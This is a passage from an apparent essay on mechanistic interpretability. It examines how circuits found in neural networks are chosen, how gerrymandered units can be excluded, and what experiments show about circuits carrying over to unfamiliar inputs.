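One explanation is that a simplification keeps whatever varies most on familiar inputs and discards weaker features that matter on harder ones. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two dimensions of its activity preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based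 Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends this to tools that break a network's activity down into a learned dictionary of features. When new inputs change which directions of activity the network uses, a dictionary learned on the old inputs no longer fits. The paper also proves that this mismatch grows at most in proportion to a measure of how much the activity has shifted.

These simplified networks make the head cruder, whereas a circuit removes other parts of the network. But a circuit running alone is also a simplified version of the network, and researchers choose what to remove by looking at familiar inputs. In the bracket experiment, the original head kept working on new arrangements, and only the researchers' simplified version failed. A circuit's failure on new inputs may likewise result from how researchers chose its parts rather than from a change in what the network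 does.

### Failures inside the original task

Some failures occur within the task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from their networks, instead of averaging over all inputs. They tested the indirect object circuit, the circuit for dates, and a circuit that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

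They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the network and the circuit give to every possible next token:

divergence = sum over all tokens of: network's probability × log(network's probability / circuit's probability)

The divergence is zero if the circuit and the network agree exactly. If the network were certain of one word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

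The ablation used activity from an altered prompt. In one version, the altered prompt matched the original as in earlier work, for instance by mentioning the same place and object. A harsher version paired any original prompt with any altered one. Each version used a million pairs.

| Circuit | Matched prompts: average | Matched prompts: worst | Any prompts: average | Any prompts: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
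| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Dates | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher version by arguing that the indirect object algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. That is a fair test of the algorithm but a less fair test of the circuit, which researchers selected for preserving the difference between two names, not the probability of every word. In many of this version's worst cases, the circuit's top choice was "them".

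Failures in the matched version are harder to dismiss. In one prompt, Brandon and Rachel enjoy themselves at a garden, and the last sentence begins "Rachel gave a kiss to". The network favours "Brandon", but the circuit strongly favours "Rachel". Such failures are rare, since 99% of the pairs had a divergence below about 2.5. In the harsher version, the circuit did especially badly on romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, possibly because parts of the network outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts.

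Defenders of the task-relative view can't attribute these failures to another phenomenon, because the prompts come from the task the circuit is meant to explain. They can accept that the circuit is incomplete, or restrict their claim to other objects and test the narrower claim on new prompts. Such failures aren't inevitable. On matched prompts, the circuit for dates never had a divergence above 0.60, and even in its ten worst cases its most likely answers were all permissible years.

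## Gerrymandered units and how to exclude them

Critics of narrow circuits worry about gerrymandered units, which are collections of parts that fit the chosen data but have no unity apart from that choice. The name comes from politics, where a party draws an electoral district around the voters it wants, however odd the shape. The indirect object circuit has a less serious problem, because its heads clearly work together on most sentences even though it does badly on some about kisses and necklaces.

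### A patchwork with a perfect score

Suppose a network adds two single-digit numbers. Subnetwork A handles sums written in digits, such as "3 + 4". Subnetwork B, which has no connections to A, handles sums written in words, such as "three plus four". A switch detects the format and lets only the matching subnetwork affect the answer. There are 100 sums in each format, and the network gets all 200 right.

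A researcher lists 50 of the sums in digits and defines a "unit", the patchwork, that consists of A on those 50 prompts and B on every other prompt. The researcher also defines a padded unit, made up of A and half the neurons of B. The researcher then keeps each unit in turn, along with the switch, and ablates everything else. The table gives the share of prompts on which each unit matches the network's answer, assuming that half of B is useless without the other half.

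| Unit | 50 listed sums in digits | Other 50 sums in digits | 100 sums in words | All 200 sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Padded unit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Patchwork | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Whole network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four score perfectly on the listed prompts. The patchwork also looks necessary on those prompts, because ablating it there means ablating A, and the network can't answer them without A.

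The patchwork and the network both use different subnetworks on different prompts, which alone doesn't make a unit gerrymandered. The patchwork is gerrymandered because it selects subnetworks by whether a prompt is on the researcher's list, and nothing in the network responds to that. The network's own switch responds to the format of the sum.

Researchers normally define a circuit as a fixed set of parts, so nobody is likely to publish this patchwork. But a milder version has occurred in the indirect object circuit, where the choice of positions supplied part of the answer on prompts that repeat "Mary".

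### Four quarters of a neuron

Dividing a system in the wrong places can also produce gerrymandered units. Franklin-Hall illustrates this with a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. In the textbook account, the incoming neurotransmitter opens channels in the membrane, sodium flows in, and more channels open along the neuron until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release.

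The rival account divides the neuron into quarters along its length. The incoming neurotransmitter changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases neurotransmitter. This account is true and describes organised parts that affect one another, but it seems to explain almost nothing. Anyone can construct a similar account of any other phenomenon, so mechanists need a principle that separates good parts from bad ones.

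Franklin-Hall looks for that principle in four criteria that Craver gave in 2007 for real parts, and finds that quarter-neurons meet all of them:

| Criterion | What it requires | Why a quarter-neuron passes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Devices that work in different ways can detect the part | Several kinds of device can measure its properties, and no device shows where one part ends and another begins |
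| Manipulability | People can use the part to change something else | Changing one quarter changes the next |
| Plausibility | The part exists outside contrived or diseased conditions | Every healthy neuron has four quarters |
| Stability | The part has a stable cluster of properties | It goes on relaying the signal for as long as the neuron works |

Stability is the most promising of the four, but it is hard to decide how much stability to require. If a part needs only some stable properties, quarter-neurons qualify. If parts must be as stable as possible, only fundamental particles qualify, and biologists could no longer count proteins as parts, because proteins fall apart outside a narrow range of acidity.

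Franklin-Hall tries an intermediate standard, which requires a part's relevant properties to last through all the conditions in which the whole behaviour lasts. A quarter-neuron meets this standard, even though it changes in some way whenever anything inside it changes, because its relevant property is its capacity to relay the signal, and that capacity lasts through all those conditions. Mechanists who object that this is an odd property to pick would need an account of which properties are good ones, and they haven't provided one.

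Craver's mutual manipulability test doesn't exclude gerrymandered units such as a quarter of a neuron, since changing the quarter changes the neuron's output and stimulating the neuron changes the quarter. Defining good parts as the ones competent scientists use doesn't help either. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognise as a species.

Dividing GPT-2 small's 12 layers into four blocks of three would produce gerrymandered units like quarter-neurons. Each block changes the residual stream, and the next block takes the result as input. Patching experiments would confirm this account on any prompt, but it wouldn't help anyone understand why the network prefers "Mary" to "John".

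Franklin-Hall's objection shows that these criteria are not a complete standard. A mechanist can reply that the textbook account answers many more questions about what would happen if something were different. For example, it predicts the effect of a poison that blocks sodium channels, while the account in quarters does not include channels. This reply gives a reason to prefer channels, but it makes the quality of a division a matter of degree, and the ranking depends on which questions people want answered.

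### Thousands of explanations for one small network

It would matter less that the criteria are loose if researchers' own tests usually left one candidate standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough for them to try every possibility. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including these:

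- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

They began by running every possible circuit as its own network, and found 85 that made no errors. For each one, they searched for ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could serve as each algorithm's intermediate gates. A match counted as perfect if swapping in activity from another input always changed the network's output as expected under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

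The problem got worse as the networks grew. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations by the circuit-first method and 8 by the algorithm-first method. With five neurons, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first counts are too low, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

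Some of these explanations are compatible. Two circuits may differ only by an idle neuron, and a network could compute the same gate in two places. Different algorithms for a single circuit are harder to reconcile. More test inputs wouldn't resolve the conflict, because XOR has only four inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, and the explanations already cover all four.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test a method based on this idea, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and built 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the list first and two use counting. The method compares the internal activity of two sets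 of networks and gives a score near 1 when it can't distinguish them. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

A method like this could reduce thousands of explanations to a few families, but it wouldn't show which family is right. For trained language models, Sun and Toneva create the extra implementations by altering components outside a circuit that researchers have already found, so a badly chosen circuit would distort the comparison.

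### Mapping any algorithm onto a network

The algorithm-first method relies on a theory called causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm and a map that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two agree:

translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

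*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether x₁ equals x₂ and whether x₃ equals x₄, then checks whether the two answers agree. In the network, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). These neurons have equal values only when x₁ = x₂, so the map can compute the algorithm's first answer from them. A researcher can replace both neurons' values with those from a run on another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted output.

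The map in this example is simple, but the definition allows maps of any complexity. In philosophy of mind, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that if the mapping from physical states to computational ones is loose enough, an ordinary object such as a rock implements any finite automaton, a simple kind of computer. Geiger and colleagues note that such "triviality arguments" convinced many people that stricter criteria were needed.

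Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for neural networks. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
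5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a perfect abstraction of the network, as long as the swapped values come from actual inputs or from earlier swaps. By the second assumption, a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from a layer and compute the value of the algorithm's variable. A swap may then create a combination of values that no input produces, but by the third assumption, the map can translate it into activity that leads to the required output. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and the network contributes very little.

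Researchers can learn such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map and looked for an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names in indirect object sentences. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Untrained models of every size, with random weights, reached 100% accuracy on the swaps. The theorem doesn't cover them, because they can't do the task, so the problem also occurs in models outside the proof.

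Restricting the maps to linear ones, which can only rotate or reflect a layer's activity, seems to help exclude gerrymandered units. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map was almost perfectly accurate throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say this doesn't give them a principled reason to prefer linear maps, and those maps sometimes scored higher than the model. There is also evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

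*Parasite Features* (2026) shows, with theory and experiments, that even linear maps can mislead by linking causally unrelated features so that together the features imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Relevance and minimality

One way to exclude gerrymandered units is to require that every part be causally relevant, which rules out some bad explanations. In another of Franklin-Hall's examples, the neuron's membrane vibrates slightly whenever neurotransmitter binds to it, but the vibration has no effect. An account in which binding causes release by way of the vibration would predict the release correctly, but an experimenter could refute it by stopping the vibration. The padded unit fails the same test, since ablating half of B never changes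 an answer to a sum in digits. The quarter-neurons pass, and so does the patchwork on the listed prompts, where it is identical to A.

Minimality goes further and requires the smallest set of parts that can perform the task. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different candidate just because it has one more node.

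A larger experiment gives minimality more support. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five other models with the same architecture. Those five shared a training recipe and differed only in their random starting point. All six models preferred the right name on at least 98.9% of indirect object prompts. In each model, the researchers took the 14 attention heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differed only in which name they repeated, so they had opposite answers. For each subset, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs at the last word of one prompt with their outputs on the other prompt. A swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer.

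| Largest number of heads swapped | Best success rate, GPT-2 small | Best success rate, five other models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 29.0% to 47.7% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 90.5% to 97.5% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 99.0% to 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% to 100% |

At a required success rate of 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the other models needs two. Only one set of that size passed in each model's pool of 14. So once researchers fix the candidate parts, the test and the threshold, minimality can pick out a single set.

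But each of those choices affects the result. If the required rate were 91%, GPT-2 small would need four heads, and at 95% two of the other five models would need three. The result also depends on the test. GPT-2 small's three heads are all S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which steer the name movers, and none is a name mover itself. The swap shows which heads can redirect the answer, not which heads are enough to produce it. This helps explain why one study found 3 heads and another found 26.

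The experiment also shows that researchers can't infer the size of a circuit from how well a network performs. He and colleagues found the same thing in 30 small recurrent networks that tracked whether a sequence had contained an odd number of 1s. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but at the 90% threshold, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. This difference in size isn't evidence that any of the circuits is gerrymandered, because networks can do the same job in different ways.

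Minimality is also hard to establish, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. In larger language models, He and colleagues needed between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions to rule out every pair of heads. There are more than 10²⁷ sets smaller than the 26-head circuit, far too many to test one by one. Small samples also introduce errors. When the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, judging it by its raw score on 100 prompts led to a false claim of success 38% of the time.

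Finally, a minimal set leaves out backups, even ones that are active whenever the network runs.

### Boundaries inside the system

Other remedies rely on boundaries in the system's own organisation. In 1962 Herbert Simon described many complex systems as nearly decomposable, meaning that their elements interact much more strongly within a part than between parts. In his example, a building has thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a few hours, the cubicles within a room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. The thick walls are therefore real boundaries to heat flow, regardless of how an observer chooses to divide the building.

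This works well for the adding network. A and B each have many internal connections and none to each other, so each is a natural part. The padded unit includes half of B, so its boundary cuts the connections between B's two halves. The patchwork's boundary doesn't match any pattern of connections.

Near-decomposability is harder to apply to transformers, because every component writes to the same residual stream and every later component can read from it. Researchers can measure which connections have the most influence, but the results vary with the prompt, so they have to choose some inputs before they can draw boundaries. Near-decomposability also doesn't clearly exclude quarter-neurons, since a quarter-neuron interacts with its neighbours only where they meet and has many interactions inside it.

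The philosopher James Woodward proposed a different test, modularity. If a mechanism has separate parts, it should be possible to change how one of them works without changing how the others work. This excludes some bad divisions, such as dividing a clock into left and right halves. The line between the halves runs through gears, and nobody can make one half of a rigid gear turn differently from the other.

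Modularity is either too easy or too hard to satisfy in a neural network. If it requires only that one head's weights can be edited without changing any others, any collection of weights counts as modular. If it requires that one head's role can be changed without changing the other heads' roles, the indirect object circuit fails, because backup heads start copying names when researchers ablate the name movers. The circuit fails even though the name movers are among its best understood parts.

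### Parts that work elsewhere

In 1996 Glennan proposed a requirement that bears more directly on projection. He required the parts of a mechanism to be robust, meaning that they have properties of their own apart from their place in it. It should be possible in principle to remove a part and study it in another setting. The valve in a water tank meets this requirement because a plumber can take it out and see that it still opens and closes. Craver also has a criterion called robustness, but it concerns only whether different devices can detect a part.

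Glennan's projection requirement applies to a mechanism's parts. A claim about a valve has to hold outside the tank, but the arrangement of tank, float, lever and valve doesn't have to work anywhere else. This fits Glennan's later acceptance of one-off mechanisms. Someone can therefore apply the requirement to attention heads and keep the task-relative view for circuits.

The duplicate token heads and induction heads in the indirect object circuit pass this kind of test because they behave as expected on random tokens. The patchwork fails because it has nothing distinctive to study outside the researcher's list, where there is only A and B.

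Requiring parts to be robust in Glennan's sense doesn't exclude every bad part. Physiologists have long removed lengths of a squid's nerve fibre and watched them carry impulses in a dish, so a slice of a neuron can meet the requirement. The requirement may also exclude some good parts. A head whose output affected only the name movers might have no visible role in text without names, even though it was essential to the circuit.

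### Whether projection does better

Supporters of the projection requirement would apply it to the whole unit, which clearly helps in one respect. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on indirect object sentences with one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on sentences with entirely different names. They conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in causal abstraction, since a map that has only memorised its training data doesn't show how the network works. Geiger and colleagues also argue that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

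Projection can't be the only standard, though. The four blocks of layers in GPT-2 small hold for every input, as does the complete network, and the four quarters of a neuron hold in all conditions in which the neuron works. If holding widely were enough, these would be among the best units available.

Another problem is that ranking the adding network's units by how widely they hold would put the patchwork above A, the subnetwork that actually does all the sums in digits. The patchwork matches the network on 150 of the 200 sums, while A matches it on only 100.

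A researcher who may revise the patchwork can also make it fit any finite set of new tests. If it fails on "8 + 5", the researcher adds that prompt to the list, so the patchwork now consists of A on "8 + 5" and passes every test again. As with "grue", some definition always fits all the cases so far.

This trick depends on changing the definition after seeing the result. If the researcher has to fix the list in advance, and someone else then draws ten sums in digits at random, each has a 50% chance of being on the list. The patchwork matches the network on all ten with a probability of

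(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

A does not have this difficulty. New tests are therefore good evidence against a patchwork defined before the tests were run, but not against quarter-neurons, which fail to explain for a different reason.

### Whether a real unit has to project

A unit might fail to project and still not be gerrymandered. Suppose the adding network wrongly answers "7 + 7" with 15 because of a small subnetwork, C, that becomes active only for that prompt. When researchers ablate C, the answer changes to 14 and nothing else changes. When they copy C's activity into the run for "2 + 3", the network answers 15 there too.

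C seems to be a genuine unit, even though it explains only one answer to one prompt. It is a distinct, minimal part of the network with its own connections, and anyone who wants to correct the mistake has to find it. But if the phenomenon is that answer, C does nothing for any other input, so the projection requirement excludes it.

A supporter of the projection requirement could reply that C does support a prediction about a new case, since copying its activity changes the answer to "2 + 3". This reply has some force, because a unit that supported no predictions beyond the observations used to choose it would only be a record of those observations. But the prediction is about a new intervention. When supporters apply the requirement to circuits, they usually ask whether the unit keeps working when the inputs change, and C does not meet that stronger demand.

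C and the patchwork both have narrow boundaries, but researchers can tell them apart by testing inputs outside those boundaries. Changing "7 + 7" to "7 + 6" makes C inactive, so the network itself limits where C operates. Changing a listed sum in digits to an unlisted one leaves A working and B off, so the patchwork's boundary exists only on the researcher's list. Both checks require running the network on inputs outside the original phenomenon, but neither requires the unit to work on them.

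## What experiments show about circuits carrying over

Researchers have looked for boundaries like these in trained networks, where nobody knows in advance which parts belong together. Some keep the task the same and vary the inputs, while others compare circuits for different tasks. In both kinds of study, it is easy to mistake evidence about the method that found a circuit for evidence about the network.

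### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a network uses different circuits for common and rare words. Their main task is copying, which doesn't depend on what the words mean. The network reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and must then produce the target. A shortened prompt might be "river chair window lemon stone cloud river chair window", where the right answer is "lemon".

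One study grouped words by how often they occur in the training text of five Pythia models. Each of the four groups contained 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths. A fifth condition used words from all four groups, with more common words appearing more often. The researchers made three datasets for each condition and ran Automatic Circuit Discovery on every dataset in each model, which gave 75 circuits (5 conditions × 3 datasets × 5 models).

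In the table, an overlap of 1 would mean two circuits have exactly the same edges. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which a circuit running alone gives the right word.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own words | Accuracy on other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
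| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency conditions share little more than a third of their edges, yet they work almost as well on each other's words as on their own. Two circuits for the same condition overlap only slightly more, so most of the variation comes from repeating the search on new prompts. Word frequency has a small effect on which edges the search selects. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the network copies rare words by one mechanism and common words by another. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between edge overlap and performance phantom specialisation.

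Their explanation is that the network contains interchangeable routes. Suppose two edges can each carry the same information. Removing one barely changes the output, so the search discards it and then has to keep the other. A slight difference in the prompts can determine which edge is kept.

This also explains a result about the edges that the circuits share. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges found in all five conditions achieve only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore share a core that accounts for nearly all of their accuracy, but only if "shared" means "found in most conditions". Requiring an edge to appear in all five excludes routes that the network uses but the search sometimes misses.

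The averages in the table hide a weakness in how circuits for common words handle rare ones. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on the two more common groups of words were only 71.7% accurate on the two rarer groups, while circuits found on the rarer groups were 92.1% accurate on the more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Even so, someone who had found only a circuit for common words would have overestimated how well it handles rare ones.

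Another of their experiments tests the network directly, without using the circuits. They ran a model on two prompts and copied its activity at the last position from one run into the other. At the best layer, in models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time. This rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same group of words. The one remaining effect of frequency is that the models reach their answer in later layers when the words are rare, and nobody has explained why.

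Bayat Makou and colleagues then repeated the main comparison on a grammatical task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to match a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. The circuits again differed in their edges and transferred broadly. But the circuits for rare nouns weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better in the opposite direction from before.

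These results show whole circuits carrying over to prompts with new words but the same layout, which is the easiest kind of transfer. Nainani and colleagues made a harder change by repeating both names in the indirect object task.

The differences in edges are mainly evidence about the discovery method, which raises a question about the two families of circuits that Franco and colleagues found for different name orders. Running each family's circuits on the other's prompts would be a better test than comparing edges, but Bayat Makou and colleagues note that nobody had done this.

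### A control with two real mechanisms

Broad transfer would mean little if these tests could not detect a real difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of each prompt tells the network which to follow. Under one rule, the network finds an earlier occurrence of a given token and answers with the token that came after it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a table of pairs memorised in training.

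Seven of the ten networks learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. So before searching for any circuits, the researchers knew that these six networks had two mechanisms.

Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule was only 58% accurate on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The researchers also took the edges common to all conditions, added the further edges from one condition's circuit, and measured how much accuracy rose:

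transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own words and by 0.733 on other words, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across the five Pythia models. In the networks with two rules it was about −6%, so edges for one rule did not help with the other.

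So the tests can detect two mechanisms when they are as different as looking something up in the prompt and recalling it from memory. Any difference between copying "river" and copying a rarer noun would probably be much smaller, and the control doesn't show that the tests could detect a difference that small.

Circuits in the copying study had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own words. The advantage nearly vanished when the researchers ablated with zeros and was no longer statistically significant when they ablated with averages, so they conclude that it came from the original form of ablation. But the three largest models could barely do the task when ablated with zeros, so their accuracy was too low to show much of a difference. The researchers also kept or removed each edge at all positions in the prompt at once, so they would have missed cases where two groups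 of words used the same edge at different positions.

### How coarse evaluation raises scores

Researchers can test a selected set of edges alone in two ways. The strict test keeps only the selected edges. The coarse test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the search selected two, the strict test keeps two and the coarse test keeps all 100.

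Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the edges found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 12% on the strict test and 97% on the coarse one, a gap of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. The coarse test made a badly incomplete set of edges look almost perfect because it let information travel through connections the search had excluded.

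The 85 points apply to this incomplete core. A full circuit in the same model scores 88% on the strict test, so coarse evaluation could add at most 12 points. The coarse test, which keeps everything the chosen heads send, is reasonable when researchers claim only that those heads matter, but they need the strict test if they claim to have found the connections. Two circuits that share most of their heads may share far fewer of their edges, so researchers who report that "the circuit" carries over should specify whether they tested heads or edges.

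### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Anani and colleagues tried to remove the instability instead of measuring it. Their method, which they call certified circuits, works with any procedure for finding circuits:

1. Delete examples from the dataset at random, and find a circuit using those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep a part only if nearly all the runs include it.

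They proved that the parts kept this way stay the same if someone makes up to a certain number of changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example. The number is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

where p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree. For image classifiers, they used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. For the task of completing dates, p was as high as 0.99, and the guarantee covered 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. With so many deletions, each run used one prompt on average. An edge survived only if the method selected it for almost any prompt.

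The guarantee means that the discovery method would have found the same circuit from a slightly different dataset, but not that the circuit works on unfamiliar inputs. To test this separately, Anani and colleagues found a circuit in ResNet-101, an image classifier, for each of 100 kinds of object, using 50 ordinary photographs of each kind. They then tested the circuits on harder images of the same kinds of object.

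| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller. On ordinary photographs, they did best with about a third of the network's channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary circuits.

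These figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because the researchers tested the crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles and counted how often it answered "crocodile". A circuit that gave that answer to every picture would score 100%. The experiment shows that the circuit is sufficient to produce the label, but not that it can distinguish crocodiles from logs. The circuit also behaves differently from the network, which got only 7% of the hardest photographs right. On most of the other 93%, the circuit gave the right label where the network gave a wrong one, so it doesn't explain the network's behaviour there.

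The language results are harder to achieve by always giving the same answer, because the right name or date changes from prompt to prompt. Anani and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on indirect object sentences with a distracting clause, in which one person looks around a school while the other talks about a snack. The certified circuit got all 100 of these prompts right, and the full network got 98. But the circuit needed 49% of the network's edges for its best score on them, compared with 13% on the original prompts. For dates, about 1% of the edges were enough for a perfect score on both kinds of prompt. The researchers chose the circuit size that worked best on each test, which someone facing unfamiliar inputs couldn't do.

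### Using circuits to predict generalisation

A network may generalise well even if a circuit taken from it doesn't. Two studies examine whether the network itself generalises better when its circuits for different inputs are similar.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scored every edge by how much removing it changes the result, rather than sorting edges into those inside and outside a circuit. Sun then ranked the edges by score for each of two sets of inputs and measured the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when they are identical.

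The main experiment used addition in Gemma-2 2B. Sun varied the length of each number from one to eight digits, which gave 64 kinds of sum. These fell into about five groups when Sun linked the kinds whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. Sums with the longer number first were in a different group from sums with the longer number second. Order shouldn't matter in addition, but it also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%.

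The number of groups depends on the chosen threshold. At 0.4 there is a single group for all addition, and as the threshold approaches 1 there are 64. This is the difficulty Craver raised about counting mechanisms. The five groups match the model's errors, which is a reason to take them seriously, but the match is only a correlation.

Sun also found that similar circuits aren't always desirable. In logical expressions that contain only "not", adding brackets never changes the answer. The small language model phi-1.5 still used different circuits with and without brackets, and brackets reduced its accuracy by 40%. When an expression contains both "not" and "and", brackets can change the answer, so a model that handles them correctly should process the two versions differently. Phi-1.5 did, and its accuracy was more stable. Whether a circuit should carry over therefore depends on whether the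 two inputs require the same computation.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared circuits across visual styles. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".) They trained 48 image classifiers, using four architectures, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. The images show seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each classifier on three styles and tested it on the fourth.

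They found a separate circuit for each kind of object in each style, and scored the classifier using only the styles it had trained on:

alignment = average similarity of circuits for the same object − average similarity of circuits for different objects

Suppose a classifier's dog circuits for photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, and its horse circuits 0.7, while the two dog-horse pairs have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2. Its alignment is the average same-animal similarity minus the average dog-horse similarity, or 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The subtraction matters because a classifier that used one circuit for everything would have perfectly stable circuits but could not tell a dog from a horse.

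Ranking the 48 classifiers by alignment gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the unseen style, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on the familiar styles and 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare a network's activity instead of its circuits. On two larger sets of images, the correlations for alignment were 0.82 and 0.79.

This seems to conflict with the copying study, in which differences between circuits were almost unrelated to how well they worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that pooling different models can create false patterns. In their data, two properties of circuits had a correlation of 0.96 across all five models but about 0.01 within a single model. Banerjee and colleagues partly answer this worry by also reporting correlations of 0.91 to 0.95 among classifiers with the same architecture.

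A more likely explanation is that the two studies cover different situations. All but the smallest Pythia model could copy both rare and common words, so among those models there were no failures that circuit differences could have predicted. The image classifiers varied widely in how well they classified images in a new style. Alignment may help identify a classifier that will generalise, but Banerjee and colleagues never ran a circuit found in one style on images in another. Their proof that the ranking becomes reliable as the number of styles grows also assumes that better-aligned classifiers generalise better, which they checked experimentally but didn't prove.

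### Circuits for six different tasks

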